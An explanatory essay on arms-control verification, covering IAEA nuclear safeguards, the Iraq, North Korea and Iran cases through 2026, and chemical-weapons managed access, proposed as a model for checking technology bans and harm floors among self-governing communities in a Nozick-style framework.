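# Arms-control inspections as a model for checking restrictions inside self-governing communities

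## What would have to be verified inside self-governing communities, and why look to arms control?

In arms control, verification means gathering evidence about a party's conduct and using it to judge whether the party is keeping a rule. International inspectors have worked inside nuclear plants since the 1960s and inside chemical plants since the 1990s. During the later Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missile silos by satellite. These checks let states rely on a treaty without trusting the other signatories.

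Political philosophers have proposed a scheme that raises the same problem on a smaller scale, though they have written little about inspection. People would sort themselves into self-governing communities under a common authority that enforces the few rules binding everybody. If one of those rules bans making pathogens that could kill millions, the authority has to find out whether each community obeys, without itself becoming the government that the communities' founders wanted to escape.

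### What the proposals leave to the centre

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the idea its classic form in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). He denied that one kind of society is best for everyone, and concluded that utopia should be a framework in which people start, join and leave communities as they like. The framework is libertarian, but communities within it need not be, and may restrict which books circulate, regulate sexual behaviour, or refuse to let a member opt out of equal sharing.

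Nozick's central authority stops communities from invading one another and seizing people or assets, settles conflicts they cannot settle peacefully themselves, and enforces each person's right to leave. It must also somehow ensure that children learn what alternatives the world contains. He recognized difficulties with the last two tasks. A member may wish to leave while still owing the community for an education or awaiting punishment, and parents may think it vital that their children never hear of a sexually free settlement a hundred miles away. He expressly put aside the question of how to control an authority strong enough for these tasks, saying he had nothing special to add to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances.

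The political theorist Chandran Kukathas gives the centre a smaller role. In *Liberalism and Multiculturalism*, Kukathas (1998) says liberalism's only concern is to uphold the framework of law within which individuals and groups can function peacefully. His book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) pictures a liberal society as a sea and its associations as islands. Norton (2003) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that the society counts as liberal because people may move between the islands, whatever the rules on each. According to Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, his theory limits a community's power over its members only by prohibiting slavery and physical coercion. Even these limits are weaker than they sound, since Kukathas concedes that genital mutilation could continue and that children would stay at the mercy of their groups.

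Kukathas's later article *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* (2009) comes closest to the subject of inspection. It compares two imaginary societies. In the Federation of Liberty, communities leave one another alone unless attacked. In the Union of Liberty, one standard of freedom holds inside every community, and outsiders may intervene to enforce it. An oppressed member of a Federation community may appoint an agent to free her, but would-be agents have no right to demand to inspect the premises or records to find out whether anyone inside wants their help. Kukathas admits that such a federation could contain slavery, but he still prefers it because the Union needs a central judicial body with the final say on when to intervene, and he thinks the most powerful groups would probably capture that body.

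Anyone who proposes an inspectorate must answer Kukathas's objection about capture. But his cases all concern harm that a community does to its own members. A community that secretly builds a weapon endangers people who never joined it. The Federation allows those people to defend themselves, but to do so they must learn of the secret programme before the attack, and the Federation gives them no right to inspect.

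The longest list of central tasks comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), in which a wizard reveals an empty archipelago to anyone with enough like-minded friends to start a colony. A united government, UniGov, oversees the colonies. It bans war and keeps an army, funded by the communities, to crush invaders. It stops externalities, the harms that one community's activities impose on others, and shields each community from unwanted media and goods. Anyone may walk into a UniGov embassy and receive free passage out, and UniGov destroys any city that tries to prevent this. It also enforces strict laws on child-rearing, and its representatives teach every child a compulsory class about the other communities and how to reach them. It taxes people who benefit from one community's expensive schooling and then move away to avoid paying for it. Alexander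 offers this arrangement as a pure case to compare real societies with, and doubts that it is practical.

None of these lists includes a ban on a technology. Alexander's externalities come closest, but his example is carbon emissions, which accumulate over decades and which outsiders can estimate from fuel use. UniGov could wait for evidence of warming before acting on them. A laboratory that breeds a lethal virus does its neighbours no harm until it suddenly does them great harm, so UniGov would need to know beforehand what was happening inside it.

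Technology of that sort is one reason the idea has returned in discussions of advanced AI. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill asks what society should aim for while companies race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. He recommends aiming for viatopia, an intermediate stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. His provisional list of its features includes very low catastrophic risk and a wide range of futures kept open. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, quotes a further aim, that many moral points of view can flourish, and reads viatopia as a broader concept that includes Nozick's utopia of many utopias. Ramsahoye takes the literature to show that Nozick's scheme is now close to a consensus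 picture of a good society after advanced AI, at least among effective altruists, rationalists and AI alignment researchers. Society can combine low risk with many ways of life only if communities that differ on nearly everything else all refrain from making a few very dangerous things, and can show one another that they are doing so.

### Technology restrictions and harm floors

A technology restriction protects outsiders through a shared rule against making, holding or using a dangerous technology. A harm floor is a shared minimum of protection that no community may deny its own members. Nozick's right to leave and Alexander's child-rearing laws are parts of a harm floor. Norton, who thinks Kukathas too permissive, would set the floor at an education for everyone, some alternative means of support for those who leave, and medical care for children whose parents refuse it. Nozick does not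 directly answer whether even a minimal state would owe a child protection from a cruel parent. Ratnapala (2005) raises this question in *Cultural Diversity and Liberal Society* and replies that parents might contract for such protection on their children's behalf, and that most people would in any case avoid a protective association that tolerated cruelty to children.

Breaking an arms-control rule leaves different evidence from breaking a rule against abuse. A uranium enrichment plant occupies a building, draws power, and needs material that inspectors can weigh and specialised parts bought from a supplier. Abuse leaves evidence in people's bodies and memories and in clinic records and school registers, but sometimes it leaves nothing an outsider would recognise.

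Baccarini and Perhat discuss the cases of two women. Fatima, an example they take from Kukathas, lives as a wife and mother in her village and has no wish to live anywhere else. Meliha, whom they invented, leads a similarly confined life but detests it, and stays only because she does not know that there is anywhere else to go. Their daily lives would look much the same to an observer. Somebody would have to speak with each woman alone to tell the two cases apart, and be able to keep her safe afterwards.

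The common authority would also have to define the floor before anyone could inspect for it. Baccarini and Perhat hold that people are really free to leave only if they know the alternatives and have the means to live decently elsewhere. Kukathas asks for far less. *The Inviolable Conscience* (Mises Review, 2005) quotes his view that people are still free to leave even when leaving requires an extreme sacrifice.

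States built their nuclear and chemical inspections to check restrictions on technology, and developed tools suited to that job, such as seals, material accounts and chemical samples. For checking a harm floor, these inspections are a useful model for the terms on which outsiders may enter, but much less useful for deciding what to look for once inside. The Red Cross practice of interviewing prisoners in private is a closer model for that.

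There may also be a reason to give the two tasks to different bodies. A 2026 blog post, *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, likens UniGov to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, and argues that the agency works because it does only one thing. If campaigners used the IAEA to promote feminism or gay rights in Iran, the post argues, the agency would lose its credibility there and Iran would end up with the bomb. The comparison makes UniGov's mandate look narrower than it is in Alexander's essay, where UniGov does much more than protect people's right to leave. The post also offers no support for its claim about the IAEA. Still, a religious community might plausibly admit an inspector who came to count centrifuges but turn her away if she also planned to interview its daughters.

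### The vocabulary of verification

Most inspection regimes start from a declaration, the inspected party's own account of its relevant sites, materials and activities. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant. To test correctness, inspectors visit the listed sites and count what they find. Completeness is much harder to test, because counting at the listed sites cannot show that no unlisted site exists. An unlisted site could be anywhere, so searching for one takes inspectors into places that have nothing to do with the rule.

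A check can detect real violations, but it can also raise false alarms by flagging communities that have committed none. A more sensitive check usually does more of both, and where cheating is rare, false alarms can far outnumber detections. If a common authority oversaw 1,000 communities, five of which cheated, and its check flagged 90 per cent of the cheats and 5 per cent of the honest communities, it would flag on average four or five cheats and about 50 honest communities. More than nine in ten alarms would be false. An alarm from such a check could justify a closer look but not a penalty, and most of the communities examined more closely would be innocent.

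Deterrence works through the expectation of being caught. Let a community gain *G* from cheating undetected and lose *L* if caught, and let *p* be the probability of detection. If the community simply weighs expected gains against expected losses, cheating is not worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the penalty is four times the gain, any chance of detection above one in five is enough, so a check can deter without catching everyone. This holds only if the common authority can still impose the penalty when it discovers the cheating. A community that has already finished a weapon able to intimidate the authority has no penalty to fear. A credible check must therefore have a high enough chance of catching a serious violation, while others can still act on it, to deter would-be cheats and reassure everyone else.

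Intrusion is access to places, people or information that the inspected party would rather keep closed, whether or not they bear on the rule. The central difficulty is that access that reassures outsiders can also make the inspected party more vulnerable. An inspector searching a chemical plant for nerve agent may also learn how the firm makes its most profitable pesticide. The danger is greater between hostile states, because a map of weapons sites is also a list of targets. Political scientists have built formal models of this conflict between transparency and security.

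A monastery or a commune has different kinds of secrets. An inspector who opens every locked room to look for a laboratory will also learn who is ill, what people read, and who has stopped attending prayers. Kukathas's worry about capture applies especially to this knowledge, because whoever took over the inspectorate would also get its files. But someone could cheat in any room the inspectors agree to leave shut.

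### Three precedents between states

States are a hard test of whether anyone can manage this difficulty. They guard their secrets, many have armies, and no higher government can force them to admit inspectors. They have still accepted checks on some of their most sensitive activities.

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, every member except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Members may still run reactors and other civilian plants, and the IAEA uses measures known as safeguards to check that the nuclear material in them stays in peaceful use. States that adopt the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, give the agency more information and wider access.

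The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. Ordinary industry handles many of the chemicals used in these weapons, so inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit commercial plants as well as military sites. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory at short notice.

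Satellites made possible a third arrangement that required no entry. In two agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union ruled out nationwide missile defences and agreed not to start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Each side used its own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means, to check on the other. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them.

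Unlike a state, a community would rarely own a satellite, and it would live under an authority that can enter by force. Two questions remain. Which features of the nuclear, chemical and satellite regimes limited intrusion while keeping the checks credible? And would those features still work if the inspected party were a community and the inspector were perhaps an AI more capable than any human?

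## How do nuclear safeguards check what is declared and look for what is not?

To build a nuclear bomb, a state needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are much harder to get than the engineers, explosives and electronics it also needs. The diplomats who drafted the standard safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971 therefore concentrated on tracking this material (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*). Their choice made the inspectors' job manageable and spared states much intrusion, because inspectors who could account for a country's nuclear material did not need to read its scientists' correspondence.

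Every Non-Proliferation Treaty member without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement covering all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The aim is to detect in good time any diversion of a "significant quantity" of that material to weapons or unknown purposes, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

### From declaration to conclusion

The state first reports its nuclear material to the IAEA. It also gives the agency the design of every plant that will hold nuclear material, and keeps accounts that inspectors can audit. Inspectors compare each building with its design so that they know which doors and pipes material could leave through.

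For each plant the operator periodically draws up a balance:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

The material balance would be zero if measurements were perfect and nothing were stolen. A store of reactor fuel comes close to this because the fuel arrives in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. A plant that handles powder, liquid or gas is harder to check. Some material sticks to the pipes, every instrument has an error, and inspectors have to judge whether a discrepancy is larger than those errors can explain. Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent. The uncertainty is then 80 kilograms, while the IAEA estimates that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. Someone who stole small amounts over time might never be detected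 from the balance alone.

The IAEA therefore backs up the accounts with seals and cameras. Once an inspector has measured a container, she can attach a seal that shows any tampering. If the seal is intact on her next visit, she need not open the container. Cameras record activity in places such as storage pools, and unattended instruments send encrypted readings to the agency. Inspectors call the unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". It lets them rely on a measurement they made last year, and it means fewer outsiders in the plant.

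Inspectors still have to visit the plant, where they compare its records with the state's reports, then pick containers at random and weigh them, measure their radiation or take small samples for a laboratory. On a routine inspection they may go only to "strategic points", agreed places through which material should flow. Each year the IAEA uses the results to judge whether the state's declared material stayed in peaceful use.

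### How much, how soon and how many

Inspectors need to know how small a diversion of material they must catch. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium is highly enriched when the share is 20 per cent or more, and a significant quantity of it contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich it further.

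Timeliness goals set how quickly inspectors should notice a theft, based on how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon: one month for fresh highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2025) describes these goals as performance targets that determine how often and how intensively the agency inspects.

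Probability theory then tells inspectors how many containers to measure. Suppose a store holds *N* containers, the state has falsified *r* of them, and an inspector measures *n* chosen at random. The chance that she misses every falsified container is

*P*(miss) = C(*N* − *r*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The top line counts the samples that contain no falsified container, and the bottom line counts all possible samples.

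A state might have 100 containers of highly enriched uranium, each holding 5 kilograms of uranium-235. To divert one significant quantity, which is 25 kilograms, it could empty five containers and refill them with something of the same weight. An inspector who measures 45 of the 100 containers has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. If the state instead takes a quarter of the contents from each of 20 containers, the inspector needs to measure only 13 for the same chance of finding at least one that was altered.

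The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every falsified container she measures. A thief might still risk skimming because a container that is three-quarters full is harder to tell from a full one than a dummy is. Inspectors therefore make many quick, rough measurements to catch dummies and a few slow, precise ones to catch skimming. In this store, 45 rough measurements and 13 precise ones would cover both plans.

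How much access inspectors need depends on how many containers a thief must falsify. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one falsified container in a store of 100, they must measure 13 containers if 20 are falsified, 25 if ten are, 45 if five are, and 95 if only one is. Inspectors can therefore catch a violation that needs many items while leaving most of the store closed, but they must open nearly everything to catch one that needs a single item. This helps nuclear inspectors, because a bomb's worth of material often has to come from several containers. An inspector looking for a single vial of a banned virus would not have that advantage.

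The state must also be unable to predict which containers the inspector will choose, and the list of *N* containers must be complete.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had signed the treaty and accepted safeguards, and inspectors regularly visited the three facilities it had declared at its Tuwaitha nuclear research centre, near Baghdad: two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave the IAEA far wider rights of entry, and inspectors discovered that other buildings on the same site had housed a secret weapons programme. Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium there, made uranium metal and tested enrichment equipment. Iraq also had larger plants for converting and enriching uranium at undeclared sites around the country, some finished and some under construction.

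Iraq broke its agreement by hiding nuclear material, but Rosenthal and colleagues show how much gaps in the rules had helped it. Inspectors had no routine right to enter buildings next to the ones they were inspecting. Detailed reporting began only once uranium had reached a certain purity, so Iraq never had to tell the IAEA about the more than 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate it had produced at home. Workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, contained no uranium and so fell outside the reporting rules. Foreign firms that sold Iraq specialised equipment did not have to report the sales to the agency either. A state could legally build an entire enrichment plant without telling the agency until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

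The IAEA did have the stronger power to request a "special inspection" of an undeclared place if it judged the available information inadequate. But diplomats had come to see such a request as an accusation, to be made only with a compelling case, and by 1991 the agency had never used the power against an unwilling state. Before the war, at least one government already suspected Tarmiya, one of Iraq's secret enrichment sites. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have acted on such a tip without much stronger evidence.

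They also reported in 2010 that no state had made a significant diversion from declared stocks under these agreements. That judgement can cover only diversions that somebody noticed. If it is right, the accounting prevented significant diversion, and Iraq's leaders had to build a second, hidden industry, which was slower and more expensive. Inspectors at the time had no good way of looking for that industry.

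### Testing whether a declaration is complete

North Korea brought its safeguards agreement into force in April 1992 and sent the IAEA its first declaration soon afterwards. It declared a small reactor at Yongbyon and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was actually a large reprocessing plant. It said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in a single batch, from a few dozen damaged fuel elements.

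Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and wiped the insides of the sealed boxes where technicians had handled it. Half of the isotope plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 in about 14 years, and reprocessing removes the americium that has built up. The ratio of the two therefore indicates when someone last purified the plutonium. The samples showed that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times rather than once.

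The United States then gave the agency satellite pictures of two structures near the plant that appeared to be disguised stores for radioactive waste. The waste would have helped inspectors work out how much plutonium North Korea had made. When the IAEA asked to see the two sites, North Korea replied that they were military and had nothing to do with the plant. The agency's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection. The Board of Governors, the states that oversee the agency, then demanded one. North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which also failed to make it comply. The crisis led to a deal with the United States that froze the Yongbyon plants under IAEA supervision.

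The inspectors had caught a false declaration using only the old agreement and a new laboratory technique. This was possible partly because all the suspicious activity had taken place at or beside buildings they were already allowed to enter.

The agency faced a similar problem in South Africa, under much easier conditions. South Africa had run enrichment plants without inspection for years before it joined the treaty in 1991, and its first declaration did not mention a weapons programme. Investigators became suspicious of a shaft in the Kalahari Desert, apparently dug for a nuclear test, under a concrete pad used for repairing vehicles. In 1993 the government disclosed that it had built six bombs and dismantled them. It let inspectors go anywhere relevant and interview former managers and workers. Inspectors got much further in testing this declaration because the government wanted them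 to succeed.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's member states spent the next few years writing the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997. A state that adopts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste sites. It must also declare its fuel-cycle research, every building on its nuclear sites, and the manufacture and export of certain specialised equipment. Many of these activities involve no nuclear material, but a workshop that makes centrifuge rotors is a strong clue that someone plans to enrich uranium.

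The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access", which allows visits beyond the routine ones to look for undeclared activity or clear up a question. The agency must normally give at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours is enough if its inspectors are already on a nuclear site and want to see another building there. The shorter notice closes the gap that Iraq exploited at Tuwaitha, since few operators could dismantle and clean a laboratory in two hours.

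Under Article 4, the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" what a state has declared under the protocol. In material accounting, by contrast, inspectors check every stock on a fixed plan. Under complementary access, inspectors may visit declared nuclear sites and mines as they choose to confirm that nothing undeclared is there, but they may visit many other places only to resolve a question or an inconsistency. The rule protects states from a general audit of their industry and makes visits harder to predict, which helps deter cheating.

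Several other terms make visits less intrusive. The agency must give its reasons for a visit in writing. It must normally let the state explain an inconsistency before asking for access, and it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had that chance. Visits take place in working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, its officials may accompany the inspectors, and it can ask for managed access to protect its secrets.

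Away from declared sites, inspectors rely mainly on environmental sampling. They wipe walls, floors or machines with clean cloths and send the cloths to a laboratory. Handling uranium scatters particles too small to see, and a mass spectrometer can measure the mix of isotopes in a single particle. If a sample from a supposed textile warehouse contains enriched uranium, its presence needs to be explained. Inspectors can find such particles without reading documents or watching anyone work, so the method reveals a lot about whether the rule is being followed while exposing little else.

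A uranium particle can mislead inspectors because it shows only that uranium was once present on an object, not how much there was, who used it or when. In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium on centrifuge equipment in Iran, and later analysis largely supported Iran's account that the traces had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad.

States compromised on other measures to get the stronger inspections. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the agency had once proposed reporting and verification for both imports and exports of equipment, but the protocol requires routine reporting only of exports, with no systematic verification. The equipment lists leave out "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. The protocol is also voluntary, so a state that wants to hide something can decline it.

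### The broader conclusion

For a state with only the basic agreement, the IAEA can usually conclude only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Where the protocol is also in force, the agency can conclude that *all* nuclear material did. It draws this "broader conclusion" only after finding no sign of diversion and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Its evaluation combines declarations and inspection results with trade data, satellite images, published research and information from other governments. The agency judges the state as a whole and has no formula for giving its conclusion a probability.

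States have a practical reason to be open about the whole country and seek the broader conclusion. Once the agency has drawn that conclusion, it can reduce some of its routine inspections at declared plants, because material diverted from them would be of little use without a hidden plant to process it.

According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025. It was still evaluating another 63 states that have both the basic agreement and the protocol in force.

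A fuller breakdown exists for 2024, when the broader conclusion also covered 75 states. That year the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 locations. For 61 states with the protocol and 31 without it, the agency's conclusion covered only declared material. It drew no conclusion about 15 states that still used an old version of the "small quantities protocol", a simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. The Board had decided in 2005 that the old version was a weakness in the system because it gave the agency too little information or access to confirm that those countries had so little material.

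A state that does not receive the broader conclusion has not necessarily broken the rules. In its statement, the European Union regrets that the agency again could not draw this conclusion for Ukraine, where the war has kept inspectors from verifying some previously declared material. The agency found nothing to suggest that Ukraine was trying to make a weapon.

### Iran from 2019 to the bombing

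Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to February 2021. In the second period, inspectors used complementary access at three places that Iran had never declared. They found man-made uranium particles at all three, according to the IAEA's February 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*.

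The agency believes that Varamin held a pilot plant for processing uranium between 1999 and 2003. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004, yet swabs taken in August 2020 still picked up uranium particles. Satellite pictures showed people scraping the ground at Turquzabad, a storage yard, from November 2018. Inspectors took samples there three months later and found several kinds of uranium, some of it slightly enriched. The agency concluded that containers in the yard had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both, and that someone had moved some of them intact to an unknown location. It believes that Iran tested explosives at the third site, which it calls Marivan, in preparation for using neutron detectors.

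Inspectors did not visit a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had levelled it in 2003 and 2004 and the agency saw nothing to gain. The agency still believes that technicians there drilled a disc of undeclared uranium metal into flakes, but in 2022 it stopped treating the matter as outstanding because it saw little hope of learning more. It did the same for Marivan in 2023, after Iran offered a possible explanation for the particles. The agency did not change its technical assessment of either site, so a closed file may mean only that inspectors do not expect to learn more.

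Iran has always denied the agency's account of these places. *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says that Varamin was a sodium sulphate works and that Turquzabad was an area of ordinary warehouses and scrap, where a tenant had tidied the ground before handing it back. Iran blames the particles on sabotage. It also complains that the agency relied on documents and photographs from Israel, which Iran describes as an enemy that assassinates Iranian scientists.

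The complaint about Israel has some merit. Blix argued after Iraq that inspectors could find hidden programmes only if they used information from other governments, but the governments keenest to supply it are often the suspect's enemies, and the suspect cannot easily test it. Inspectors collect swabs themselves, so although Israeli papers may have told them where to look, the particles they found are separate evidence. To dismiss that evidence, Iran had to argue that someone planted several types of uranium, and it had produced no support for this that satisfied the agency.

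In June 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that the three places had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. The agency did not know where the material was. On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors see it. They planned to go on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning.

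### Iran since June 2025

The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and Israel's attacks lasted until 24 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. It estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. The estimated stockpile contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, which fits the figure of ten weapons in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Iran would normally have to enrich the uranium further to make weapons of the usual design.

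In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. That autumn, inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station and four undamaged facilities in Tehran, but they did not reach any of the bombed plants. On 20 November, the Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

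Early in February 2026, the IAEA used commercial satellite pictures to spot regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, according to its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The agency asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran repeated its reply to an earlier request, that continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

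An interim peace accord in June did not settle whether inspectors would get access to Iran. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reports that Grossi read the accord as giving his inspectors access, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit them. Grossi said the inspectors would first check whether the agency's seals were still intact and whether any material was missing.

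In mid-November 2026 they had still not done that. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. They have never seen the enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the bombing. A confidential agency report, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), says the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

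At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring confused cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Both sides have a point. The bombing did stop the inspections, and one of the four accusers took part in it. But the agency maintains that the safeguards agreement stays in force under any circumstances, and Iran has also kept inspectors away from facilities that were not bombed.

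Iran also objects to what might happen to the information inspectors collect. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a letter in which Iran complained of an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran insisted that its data should not be "disclosed, misused or exploited". The agency has confidentiality rules, but a reward of that size could tempt anyone who has seen an inspector's notes. The timing of the Isfahan declaration raises a similar concern. Nobody has shown that the declaration prompted the attack, which Israel must have planned long before, but a government that expects to be bombed has a reason not to tell inspectors where its uranium is.

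### What inspectors can conclude without access

The IAEA can still learn a good deal from outside Iran. It knows what it last measured and when, and it can see from satellite pictures that a building has lost its roof or that lorries are driving to a tunnel. It can also say with confidence that Iran has not delivered reports that its agreement requires, which is a breach regardless of what has happened to the uranium.

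The agency cannot say whether Iran has diverted any material. It told Iran in January 2026 that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that no diversion had taken place, and for 2025 it drew no conclusion about the material previously declared at several Iranian plants. Failing to confirm that the uranium is still in peaceful use is not the same as finding that Iran has taken it for a bomb. The uranium may be under rubble where inspectors last saw it. Western governments and Iran can each give the account they prefer, and the agency has no evidence to correct either.

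Some of the gaps in what inspectors know began before the bombing. Since February 2021 they have had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, so they don't know how many it has. Iran also stopped applying the rule, introduced after the discoveries in Iraq, that a state must report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors could still measure the declared uranium, but losing these two checks made a hidden enrichment plant easier to build and harder to rule out.

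The problem gets worse with time. The agency aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by November 2026 it had gone 17 months without access to Iran's stockpile. If inspectors return and find their seals unbroken, they can fairly quickly recover much of what they knew. Otherwise they will have to rebuild the accounts from Iran's reports and whatever they can measure in wrecked buildings, where some of the uranium may have leaked or be impossible to reach. About 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent makes one significant quantity. If the bombing left even a tenth of the stockpile impossible to account for, the gap could hide enough material for a bomb.

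## How does managed access let inspectors in while protecting secrets?

Chemical inspectors rarely have a ledger of material to work from, as nuclear inspectors can when they return to a plant. Ordinary factories make, mix and use up toxic chemicals by the ton, and Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, compares checking them to risk assessment and spot checks rather than bookkeeping. A state making nerve agent would probably do it at a site it had never declared, so the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention wanted challenge inspections to reach any building, including a secret military one.

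No government would accept inspections unless it could protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore provides for managed access, in which inspectors enter on negotiated terms. The inspected state may cover sensitive items, but it must then find another way to address the suspicion of a violation.

### From "anywhere, anytime" to managed access

In April 1984 George Bush, then the American vice-president, presented a draft treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva. It proposed short-notice inspections that a state could not refuse, an idea that became known as "anywhere, anytime". The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors, and critics suspected that the United States had proposed the inspections expecting the Soviets to reject them. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory inspections with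 no right of refusal. American defence and intelligence officials then had to consider the prospect of foreign inspectors at their own most secret sites. By July 1991 the United States and several allies were proposing a slower procedure that gave the host much more control over what inspectors saw.

British officials learned how much protection a secret site needs by holding practice inspections at their own government facilities from the late 1980s, with one group playing the host and another the inspectors. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports the lessons as John Walker of the British Foreign Office later presented them. The most important was that no building is too sensitive for some form of access if the host prepares it carefully. Hosts also learned to look up answers rather than guess, and not to be too helpful, because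 inspectors who felt led around became suspicious.

The accusing state may send an observer along with the inspectors, and one British exercise went wrong because of this. The man playing the observer had a list of intelligence to collect and pursued it energetically, so the hosts shut him in a small room. He then called a press conference and declared that the hosts were hiding essential information.

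Other governments also ran trial inspections. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) lists Swiss and Spanish accounts of such trials among the papers submitted in the last year of negotiation. By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden and the United States had held them too. These trials are good evidence that a host can admit inspectors and still protect its secrets, but weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a cheat, because a host in an exercise has little to lose if they find something. The teams also had only about ten people, and a large site could need several times as many.

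Adolf Ritter von Wagner, the German chairman of the negotiations, handled the issue of challenge inspections himself until the British ambassador took it over in June 1992. When von Wagner presented the finished draft, he said that a request for inspection would make one state's suspicion of another a task for the whole membership, and that inspectors could pursue it without interfering in unrelated matters of national security. Mexico's delegation recalled how hard some governments had found it to accept even the smallest change to this part of the text.

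### A challenge inspection by the clock

Suppose one member believes that a military laboratory in another, which has never appeared in a chemical declaration, is making nerve agent. The laboratory is actually developing something secret but innocent, a coating that hides aircraft from radar.

The accuser sends a request to the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and to its Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. The request must describe the site, name the airport or other point of entry, and identify the rule the host may have broken and the information behind the suspicion. Tucker points out that the treaty requires only a "concern", sets no standard of evidence, and lets the accuser keep its sources secret.

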